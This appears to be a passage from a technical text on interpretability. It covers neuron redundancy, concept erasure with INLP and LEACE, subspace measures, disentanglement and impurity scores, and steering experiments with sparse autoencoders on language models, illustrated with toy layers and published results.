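A test that takes less computation is to keep a random subset of neurons and measure how well a probe does with them. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) did this with the next-to-last layer of 30 image models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. In a ResNet50, where that layer has 2,048 neurons, a probe on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer when sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten categories.

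They define *diffused redundancy* as 1 − f/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that reaches, on average, a set share of the full layer's performance. The table uses a share of 90%, so a value of 0.90 means a random tenth of the neurons is enough to reach 90% of the full layer's performance.

| Model (neurons in the layer) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
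|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The same ResNet50 layer is highly redundant for CIFAR-10 but much less so for telling 102 kinds of flower apart, so redundancy depends on the task as well as the layer. Redundancy also shrank when the researchers trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed about 90% of them. Dropout made almost no difference, although it randomly switches off neurons during training and so might be expected to spread information across them.

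A random subset of k neurons did about as well as the first k principal components when k was above about 20% of the layer. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a large enough random subset captures most of the variation that k dimensions can hold. Small subsets lost accuracy mainly on a few categories, which an average over all categories would hide.

Results like these don't show whether single neurons carry a concept. Suppose we keep 20 features at random from a layer of 100. If the layer contains ten perfect copies of a concept, about 90% of the draws include at least one copy, and the average accuracy is 0.95. If all 100 features are noisy votes, the average is 0.97. The averages are close, but in the layer with copies, accuracy falls to 0.5 when a draw misses all ten. Nanda and colleagues saw little variation between draws, which fits noisy votes better, though they made only five draws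 for each subset size. Random removal is also a milder test than the removal curve, which removes the best features first.

### Separate blocks and how the output combines them

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, split layers into four non-overlapping blocks of units before running any tests. Shu uses the term *shared encoding* for cases where a change to the input leaves a recognisable trace in every block. In an ordinary distributed code, each block might instead hold a fragment that is recognisable only in combination with the others.

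Shu blended a faint texture into only the background of 1,024 bird photographs. He estimated the resulting change in the layer's activations twice, once from one block and once from the other three, and subtracted the average response to that texture. The two estimates agreed much better when they came from the same photograph than from different photographs with the same texture. The cosine similarity was 0.555 to 0.595 higher in one layer of a ResNet-18 and 0.874 to 0.884 higher in a vision transformer. These comparisons used only 16 dimensions, which covered 42% of the response in the ResNet-18 and 49% in the vision transformer.

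For language, he tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B represent whether two named entities share an attribute. He fitted a direction using questions about one entity and tested it on questions about the other, with 256 new pairs of names. The ranking of cases was perfect in all four blocks in both models. Results were much weaker for a subtler change, a slight colour tint in the background of pet photographs, which probes on single blocks identified only 56% to 61% of the time.

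Each block is a quarter of a layer, so this standard is much looser than requiring ten perfect copies. VOTES with 100 features would pass it easily, since 25 votes are 98% accurate.

Shu also examined how the output uses what the blocks contain. A unit's contribution to the output is the change in its activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that unit, and contributions can have opposite signs. He compares the squared sum of the contributions with the sum of their squares:

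R = (t₁ + t₂ + …)² / (t₁² + t₂² + …)

Contributions of 3 and 2 give R = 25/13 = 1.9, so they reinforce each other, while 3 and −2 give R = 1/13 = 0.08, so they mostly cancel. In a classifier of pet breeds, Shu grouped the last layer's units by whether their weight for the predicted breed was positive or negative. R averaged 1.089 for changes to the animal and 0.906 for changes to the background, so the layer contained information about the background that partly cancelled on its way to the output. R depends heavily on the grouping. With all 512 units counted separately, R for the background was 9.263, because units within each group reinforced one another.

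The sign of an effect can also depend on how the prompt is phrased. In Qwen2.5, Shu added the same change to the activations under two phrasings of a prompt, with the same two answer words. The average effect on the model's preference was +0.0065 logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) with one phrasing and −0.0018 with the other. The sign did not reverse in Llama-3.2.

In a vision transformer, weakening one 384-unit group's response to a background change by 10% increased the change's average effect on the choice between two bird species and reduced its average effect on the choice between two others. Weakening a second group's response had the opposite effects. The same units can therefore strengthen a concept's influence on one decision and oppose it on another. The differences were tiny, at most 0.0004 logits, and only 97 of 264 images individually showed both shifts for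 the first group.

### Removing directions instead of features

Removing features to erase one concept can also erase others when concepts don't line up with individual features. In MIXED PAIR, we have to delete both features to get rid of A, which destroys B as well. But A is half the features' sum, so it lies along the direction (1, 1). Subtracting each point's component along that direction turns (A + B, A − B) into (B, −B), which removes A completely in one step and leaves B intact.

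*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) applies this idea repeatedly. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed it as a way to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept, which gives a direction w.
2. Replace every representation x with x − (w·x / w·w)w, which removes its component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no probe beats guessing the most common class.

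"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction it uses from the representations. The paper tests this method on GloVe embeddings of 7,500 male-associated and 7,500 female-associated words. After 10 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions such as "woman" minus "man". After 35 rounds, it had fallen to 49.3%, although a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The paper concludes that "dozens to hundreds" of directions span the gender subspace, and it uses 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT.

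The number of rounds can overstate how many directions carry a concept. In the word experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues chose the male and female words by their position along "he" minus "she", so this one direction separates them perfectly. The experiment still took many rounds because other directions correlate with this one.

The number of rounds can be arbitrary. The layer in COPIES has ten carriers, but the number of rounds needed to remove them depends on how the probe distributes its weight. If the probe puts all its weight on one copy, each round removes only that copy, and the procedure takes ten rounds. A probe that spreads its weight evenly finds the direction along which all ten copies move together, so one round sets them all to zero.

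Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the count can change even when the information and the type of probe stay the same. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the concept be whether S is positive. If the representation is (S, N), one round removes S and leaves N, which carries no information about the concept.

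Now change the coordinates to (S + N, N). No information is lost, because subtracting the second number from the first gives S back. The best probe does this subtraction, so its direction is (1, −1). But projecting this direction out leaves a multiple of S + 2N, from which a probe can still predict the concept with 65% accuracy. Removing the concept takes a second round, which removes everything that was left, including N.

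The gap can be much larger in practice. Jin and colleagues took the stopping rule from a study of video models that had interpreted tens of removed directions as evidence of distributed variables. They applied it to 4,000 simulated examples of an angle. In the original coordinates, the procedure counted one round in each of 20 runs. After they mixed the coordinates as above, it counted an average of 5.75 rounds, even with a limit of eight. A large count therefore doesn't establish that a concept is distributed, although the projection may still hide the concept from linear probes.

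### LEACE and the limits of its guarantee

INLP's repeated rounds are often unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the average male and average female representation. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. Most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

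In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain why this works by proving that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. A linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on the class's average representation. For any convex loss, such as log loss, its average loss on a class is therefore at least the loss it would have if every example equaled that average. If all classes have the same average, this lower bound is the loss from giving every example the same output, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

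Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. In the (S + N, N) example, the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' method sets that coordinate to zero, leaving (0, N), while LEACE subtracts only S, leaving (N, N).

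Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. The comparison was part of a test of *amnesic probing*, which removes a concept to see how a model's behaviour changes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and afterwards a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

LEACE's guarantee covers linear predictors and convex losses. PARITY already meets the condition for this guarantee, because the average representation is (0.5, 0.5) whether the concept is true or false. LEACE would therefore leave PARITY unchanged, and a decision tree would still reach an accuracy of 1.0 and a linear rule 0.75. The guarantee doesn't limit either result, because a decision tree is not a linear predictor and accuracy is not a convex loss.

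It also holds only for the data used to fit LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic probe trained on that same data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. That value therefore gives no information about new data.

He and colleagues studied another gap, which appears when the concept is correlated with something else. They wanted to share representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one, and that one coordinate has these values after erasure:

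| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 2 | 5 |
| No collapsed lung | −3 | 0 |

The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1 for patients with a tube and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 for the others, so the guarantee holds. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the value, without error, whether a patient has a tube. He and colleagues found this kind of leftover information after applying LEACE to representations of real chest X-rays, and to representations of face photographs from all four image models they tested. Their own version equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead.

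### Four measures for a concept's subspace

Researchers who look for a concept's direction usually check either that it predicts the concept or that removing it hides the concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, combine the two checks and add two more for a second concept. A *subspace* is the set of points that one or more directions span. For a gender subspace, with profession as the second concept, the measures are:

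- *Retention*: how accurately a probe predicts gender from inside the subspace.
- *Leakage*: how accurately a probe predicts gender from what remains after removing the subspace.
- *Purity*: the error rate for profession inside the subspace.
- *Interference*: the error rate for profession after removing the subspace.

High retention and low leakage mean that the subspace contains the concept, while high purity and low interference mean that it is separate from the other concept. This separation resembles the disentanglement part of the DCI scores, which apply to individual features instead of subspaces.

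Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of finding a subspace. Logistic regression uses the weights of an ordinary linear probe. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions in which classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. Centroid PCA uses the principal components of the class averages, the covariance method uses the directions that covary with the labels, and the fifth method is LEACE. To test whether the subspaces generalise, they used separate data for finding each subspace, training the probes and testing them.

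They studied gender in BERT's representations of short biographies, and both phones (individual speech sounds) and speaker identity in the speech model HuBERT. The table gives retention and then leakage, in percent.

| Method | Gender | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 / 58.2 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
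| Covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random directions | 60.3 / 99.1 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| Ideal | 99.1 / 53.5 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |

The ideal is the whole layer's accuracy for retention and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class for leakage.

For gender, logistic regression and LEACE each find a single direction that fully retains the concept. After the logistic regression direction is removed, training a new probe gives another direction, at right angles to the first, that predicts gender almost as well, with 98.7% accuracy. A new probe is only 58.6% accurate after LEACE's direction is removed.

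The gender direction is therefore not unique. This affects studies that use a probe to find a direction or subspace and then describe its geometry, such as its angle to another concept's subspace. Another subspace that predicts the concept equally well might have a different geometry. Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing such conclusions only when retention is high and leakage is low.

LEACE's retention almost exactly matches LDA's in every column, and its leakage matches the covariance method's. This follows from its formula, which measures the concept along LDA's directions but subtracts it along the covariance directions. The best direction for detecting a concept generally differs from the best direction for removing it, as in the (S + N, N) example.

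The leakage figures also show that LEACE's guarantee does not fully extend to new data. After removal, a probe could still identify phones with 29.6% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for guessing the most common one. For speakers, leakage was 54.4%. When the researchers found the speaker subspace from the same data they used to train the probes, leakage fell to the ideal level.

Purity and interference depend on which of the two concepts is removed. Removing LEACE's gender direction raised the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing its profession subspace raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace covers 28 professions, so it has many more dimensions and can overlap more with gender.

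Speaker identity was the hardest concept to confine to a subspace. The researchers had found its subspace with 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, so they repeated the experiment with 1,172 speakers and used more of HuBERT's 768 dimensions for LEACE. Purity and interference here are error rates for phones, and all values are percentages.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
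|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

After removing 500 dimensions, a probe could still identify speakers better than chance, and a probe could identify phones from the speaker subspace with about 70% accuracy. Removing 700 dimensions hid speakers almost completely but tripled the error for phones. Part of the difficulty is that new speakers can always differ in ways that earlier ones did not, whereas gender had only two labels in this study. A subspace that separates one group of speakers may therefore miss what distinguishes the next.

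## Disentanglement of concepts and features

Speakers and phones were hard to separate in HuBERT because they share many dimensions. To measure how a set of concepts shares a layer, researchers fill in a table with one row per feature and one column per concept. Each entry shows how much the feature matters for predicting the concept. *Disentanglement* is high if each row has only one large entry, so each feature carries only one concept. *Completeness* is high if each column has only one large entry, so each concept depends on only one feature. Disentanglement is a graded form of monosemanticity, while completeness is closer to measuring whether a concept is localised.

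### Scoring the table

In 2018, Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed three scores known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) restate and extend them in *DCI-ES*. Researchers first train a probe for each concept and measure R_ij, the importance of feature i for concept j, scaled so that each column adds up to 1. With a linear probe, R_ij can be the feature's absolute weight as a share of all the absolute weights. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it can be the share of the trees' improvement that comes from splitting the data on that feature. For L features and K concepts, the scores are:

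P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + … + R_iK)

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij

Each sum is a negative entropy, and the base of the logarithm keeps the scores between 0 and 1. A feature's disentanglement D_i is 1 if it matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. If a feature has an importance of 0.6 for "is French" and 0.2 for "is a question", the only two concepts on the list, its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. These have an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the feature's disentanglement is 0.19. The layer's overall disentanglement weights each feature by its total importance, so unused features don't count. Overall completeness is the unweighted average over concepts, and informativeness is 1 minus the probe's loss.

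The *Mutual Information Gap* (MIG) doesn't need a probe. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, define it for a concept z as

(I(best feature; z) − I(second-best feature; z)) / H(z)

and average the result over all concepts. The gap is 1 if one feature determines the concept and no other feature carries any information about it.

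Disentanglement requires at least two concepts. MIXED PAIR has two, and we can give each of the other toy layers an extra feature that equals a second, unrelated concept. The table gives disentanglement for the layer, and completeness and the gap for the original concept. VOTES has 25 voting features. The importances for PARITY come from a random forest.

| Layer | Disentanglement | Completeness | Mutual information gap |
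|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COPIES | 1.00 | 1.00 or 0.04 | 0 |
| VOTES | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| SUBTYPES | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| MIXED PAIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PARITY | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0 |

In MIXED PAIR, a linear probe recovers A with weights of ½ and ½ and B with weights of ½ and −½. All four importances are therefore 0.5, and both scores are 0, even though the probe recovers both concepts perfectly. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would raise both scores to 1 without changing the information in the layer.

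SUBTYPES has pure features, since each sport feature matters only for "athlete", but the column for "athlete" has five entries of 0.2. The disentanglement of SUBTYPES also depends on which concepts we list. If we add the five sports as concepts, the hockey feature matters for both "hockey player" and "athlete", which most people would consider related. Disentanglement then falls from 1.00 to 0.80, even though the layer has not changed.

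Completeness in COPIES depends on the probe's penalty. It is 1 if an L1 penalty leaves all the weight on one copy. If an L2 penalty spreads the weight evenly across the copies, completeness falls to 0.04, or to exactly 0 when the copies make up the whole layer. PARITY has a similar problem with tree-based probes. A single decision tree gains nothing from the first feature it splits on and everything from the second, so the second feature gets all the importance and completeness is 1. A forest includes trees that split on the features in either order, so it divides the importance between them.

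We can't tell from a low completeness score whether the features are substitutes, as in COPIES, or whether the concept needs several of them, as in SUBTYPES. A removal curve can separate these cases. Completeness also depends on the layer's width. If m of a layer's L features are equally important and the rest are irrelevant, completeness is 1 − log m / log L. With five equally important sport features, completeness is 0.10 in a layer of six features, 0.65 in a layer of 100 and 0.81 in a layer of 5,000.

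The Mutual Information Gap avoids the arbitrary choice in COPIES, but it uses only the columns of the table. Suppose one feature equals 2a + b, where a and b are two independent on/off concepts, and no other feature is related to either. The feature's value, from 0 to 3, determines both concepts, so the gap is 1 for each. Disentanglement is 0 because the same feature encodes both.

### Explicitness and size

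MIXED PAIR and SINGLE are equally easy for a linear probe to read, but MIXED PAIR has the lowest possible disentanglement and completeness. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added *explicitness* (E), which measures how much capacity a probe needs to reach its lowest loss. They train probes of increasing capacity, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot loss against capacity. Explicitness is

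E = 1 − A / (½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_guess − ℓ_best))

Here A is the area between the curve and its lowest level, up to the point where the curve reaches that level. The denominator is the area under a straight line from the loss of an uninformed guess at the smallest capacity to the best possible loss at the largest capacity. The score is 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any larger one, and 0 if the loss falls steadily along that line.

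For example, suppose we use decision trees with a depth of 1 to 3 and count errors as the loss. In SINGLE, a tree of depth 1 makes no errors, so explicitness is 1. In PARITY, the error rate is 0.5 at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2. The area is 0.25 and the triangle is 0.5, so explicitness is 0.5. If we extend the range to depth 5, the triangle doubles and explicitness rises to 0.75, so scores are comparable only over the same range of capacities. A layer with no information about the concept also has an explicitness of 1, because its curve is flat, so an explicitness score means little without the informativeness score.

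*Size* is S = K/L, the number of concepts divided by the number of features. Eastwood and colleagues report it because concepts tend to be easier to read from larger representations. On photographs of a robotic arm, labelled with seven properties such as the colour of the object the arm holds, explicitness rose from 0.72 for an autoencoder with 10 features to 0.93 for one with 500.

The table shows some of their other results for the same photographs. The mixed labels are a larger version of MIXED PAIR, in which every feature is a nearly even mixture of all seven properties. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few numbers, adds random noise to them, and rebuilds the image from the result. The β-VAE is a VAE with a stronger penalty, meant to encourage disentanglement.

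| Representation and probe | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, small neural network | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed labels, random forest | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| VAE, small neural network | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE, small neural network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| β-VAE, random forest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
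| Raw pixels, small neural network | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Raw pixels, random forest | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The choice of probe can change which representation looks more disentangled. With a small neural network as the probe, the β-VAE looks about twice as disentangled as the raw pixels, but using a random forest roughly reverses that ratio. The mixed labels are also easy for the neural network but harder for the random forest, because a tree splits on one feature at a time and needs many splits to undo a mixture.

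Eastwood and colleagues then tested which score best predicts how well simple probes do on new tasks. Across 30 representations, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear probes, much stronger than disentanglement or completeness. Half of the 14 tasks were to predict weighted sums of the labelled properties, and the other half were to tell whether a property was above its median. Such tasks favour explicitness because it measures how easily the properties can be read out.

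### Why unsupervised methods can't guarantee disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues asked whether a network could learn a disentangled representation without any labels. They proved that this is impossible in general, from three premises:

1. Two or more independent, continuous factors, such as an object's hue and size, generate each image.
2. The learning method sees only the images.
3. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one feature.

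The proof shows that we can always describe the same images with a different set of factors. The old factors can be converted to the new ones and back, both sets have exactly the same distribution, and changing any single old factor changes all the new ones. Starting with the new factors, converting them to the old ones and drawing the result would therefore produce exactly the same images. A method trained only on images will learn the same representation whichever set of factors generated them, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other.

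If hue and size follow a bell curve, rotating their axes by 45 degrees creates the new factors. For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert each factor to its percentile, find the bell-curve value at that percentile, rotate the axes, and reverse the first two steps. Suppose hue and size are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an object with a hue of 0.5 and a size of 0.9, the new factors are about 0.82 and 0.18. Changing only the object's size to 0.5 changes both new factors to 0.5.

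The theorem rules out unsupervised learning of disentangled representations without assumptions about both the method and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this holds even with infinitely many images. It also notes that the theorem leaves out any structure that real data might have, so some methods could still favour the right factors in practice.

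MIXED PAIR shows how an assumption can help. Its concepts take only the values +1 and −1, so the theorem, which is about continuous factors, doesn't apply. Mixing the concepts also makes the features statistically dependent, because whenever one feature is 0 the other is not. A method that assumes the layer is a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources could use this dependence to recover A and B, though it couldn't identify which was which. Sparse autoencoders instead assume that only a few latents are active on any input.

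Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, covering six kinds of VAE, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The kind of VAE and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a model with a worse penalty strength often scored higher than one with a better penalty strength.

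They found no reliable way to tell good models from bad without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures helped little. They also tried using labels on one dataset to choose settings for another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the dataset also changed, and 54.9% when the score changed too.

The methods' penalties did make the coordinates of the VAEs' noisy output less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually use the average output, before noise is added, as the representation, and in most of the methods its coordinates became more correlated as the penalty grew. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably mean that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. All these results come from simple, mostly synthetic images with independent factors.

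Most of the scores were correlated, though how strongly varied by dataset. The Mutual Information Gap correlated especially strongly with DCI disentanglement. This agreement may not hold for other kinds of network, because the Mutual Information Gap measures how far each concept is concentrated in one feature, while DCI disentanglement measures how far each feature is specific to one concept.

The theorem does not apply to *weak supervision*, which changes the second premise. The method is trained on pairs of images, and the two images in each pair are assumed to differ in only one factor. The pairs don't need labels for which factor changed. In the example above, the object shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 while its hue stays the same. Only one of the old factors changes, but both of the new ones do, so the pair is evidence for hue and size over the new factors. Locatello and colleagues suggest other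 sources of evidence, including video, where consecutive frames are related, and experiments in which the learner can act on its surroundings.

### Correlated concepts

These arguments and most of the scores assume that concepts are independent. When concepts are correlated, a score can penalise a feature for information that the concept's labels also contain. In the earlier dataset, 90% of French texts are questions and 90% of other texts are not, so a feature that equals "is French" carries 0.53 bits of information about "is a question". In a layer with one perfect feature for each concept, the Mutual Information Gap therefore falls from 1 to 0.47.

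For MIXED PAIR, the gap on this dataset rises from 0 to 0.80. The feature A + B carries 0.9 bits about each concept because it is nonzero whenever the two agree, while A − B carries only 0.1 bits. The gap is therefore higher for a layer that mixes the two concepts than for one that separates them perfectly.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, propose comparing a representation with the labels themselves. They train a non-linear classifier to predict each concept j from the part of the representation meant for concept i, and record its AUROC in a table. They then make a second table in the same way from the true labels. The *Oracle Impurity Score* is

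OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the two tables)

where k is the number of concepts. It is 0 if each part of the representation predicts the other concepts exactly as well as its own label does. On the dataset of French questions, a label for one concept predicts the other with an AUROC of 0.9. The layer with two perfect features does the same, so its impurity is 0. MIXED PAIR has an impurity of 0.52, if we assign A + B to French and A − B to questions. The score therefore ranks the two layers correctly.

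This score can miss information spread over several features, so the researchers added a *Niche Impurity Score*. For each concept, they remove the features whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold, then test how well the remaining features predict it. The score is the average AUROC over all concepts and thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means the remaining features predict the concepts no better than chance, and a score of 1 means they predict every concept perfectly.

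To compare these scores with older ones, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two artificial representations of five correlated on/off concepts. In the pure one, each feature is a random number from 0.95 to 1 when its concept is present and from 0 to 0.05 when it is absent. In the impure one, they divided each of these two ranges into 16 slices and used the slice to encode the other four concepts, so any single feature determines all five. The scores below are percentages.

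| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Niche impurity | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Mutual Information Gap | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 |

The gap did not reflect the difference at all, and the researchers suspect that its estimate of mutual information was too coarse. Locatello and colleagues, for example, estimate mutual information by sorting activations into 20 bins. With equal bins between 0 and 1, each range of 16 slices would fall into a single bin.

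Information hidden in such fine slices would be useless to a linear probe, so its importance is debatable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give some evidence that impurity has consequences in *concept bottleneck models*. These networks first predict a list of labelled concepts and then compute their output from those predictions alone, so a user can correct a mistaken concept. They compared a model that predicts concepts as probabilities with one that uses unbounded scores. The models had similar accuracy, but the one with unbounded scores was more impure. Replacing its concept predictions with the correct values made its final answers much worse, while the same correction improved the other model's answers. Changing one impure concept evidently also changed the model's information about others.

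Training with labels didn't guarantee pure features either. Concept whitening, which trains features to match labelled concepts, produced features at least as impure as those from some methods that use no labels. Weakly supervised VAEs had lower niche impurity than unsupervised ones but higher oracle impurity in some tests, and their individual features predicted the concepts less well.

These purity scores differ from the purity of a subspace, which is the error rate when predicting a second concept from that subspace. Neither requires the concepts to be independent, but only the oracle score corrects for how well correlated labels predict one another.

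### Four controlled concepts in two language models

Most work on disentanglement concerns images of simple objects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues applied its methods to language models, using sentences whose concepts they could control. A set of grammar rules generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
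- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in steps from 0 to 1 by repeating sentences that had both. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a latent that had merged the two would score badly.

The researchers trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU kind was described in the first section, the Top-K kind keeps only a fixed number of latents active, and SpADE relies on weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in space. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, on the assumption that few concepts change within each pair, much like weak supervision with pairs of images. The researchers compared these autoencoders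 with linear probes, the models' raw activations and public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

Their first measure was the *mean correlation coefficient*. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they found the latent that correlated with it most strongly in the training sentences. They then averaged these latents' correlations on the test sentences. Linear probes, which learn from labels, did much better than any autoencoder until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. Among the autoencoders, SSAEs and Top-K did best overall. The scores for probes and SpADE were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, while those for SSAEs were steady even at 1. Correlating past tense with passive voice instead gave broadly similar results.

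Even the better autoencoders fell well short of a perfect score, and the DCI-ES scores suggest this was because each concept was spread across many latents, which researchers call *feature splitting*. All the autoencoders scored low on completeness but high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness. Most latents that mattered for one concept did not matter for the others. The raw activations did not have the same high scores.

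Mueller and colleagues trained k-sparse probes to see how many latents a concept needs. For most autoencoders, the gains levelled off at about 10 latents, where the probe performed nearly as well as one trained on all the raw activations. Probes on ReLU autoencoders kept improving between 10 and 50 latents, perhaps because these autoencoders were hardly sparse. On Gemma, only about half of their latents were zero, compared with 99.4% for Top-K.

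The number 10 and the completeness score measure different things. Ten equally important latents among 32,768 would have a fairly high completeness of 0.78. Completeness falls whenever a probe assigns importance to more latents, including unnecessary substitutes. A sparse probe shows only how many latents are enough.

High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent should change only its own concept. The researchers tested this by *steering*, which means setting a latent to a chosen value and letting the model continue its computation. They took the latent most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They defined two scores:

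- *Selectivity* is the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts.
- *Independence* is the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes that steering the latents for other concepts causes in it.

The table shows average independence and then average selectivity.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
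| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.36 |

Steering moved the target in the expected direction, but average selectivity was always below 1, so the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. Some individual latents reached a selectivity of up to 1.29. Because the unintended changes are summed over seven to nine other values, even a selectivity of 0.29 means that the target changed more than twice as much as a typical unrelated value. Raising the correlation in the training data didn't consistently make steering less selective, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the low selectivity.

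The latents did not interfere with one another either. Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case the researchers report. Yet each latent affected several concepts on its own. Mueller and colleagues conclude that two features can operate separately inside a model without each affecting only one concept in its output.

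One possible explanation is that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. The researchers therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

Some of the side effects might reflect what the model has learned about language. If scientific writing is usually neutral in tone, for example, a model that shifts towards science may also shift towards neutral sentiment, even if it represents the two concepts separately. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a latent that directly affects both concepts. The experiment also covers only four concepts in narrow, generated text, and the selectivity scores come from probes on the final layer rather than from the text the models wrote.

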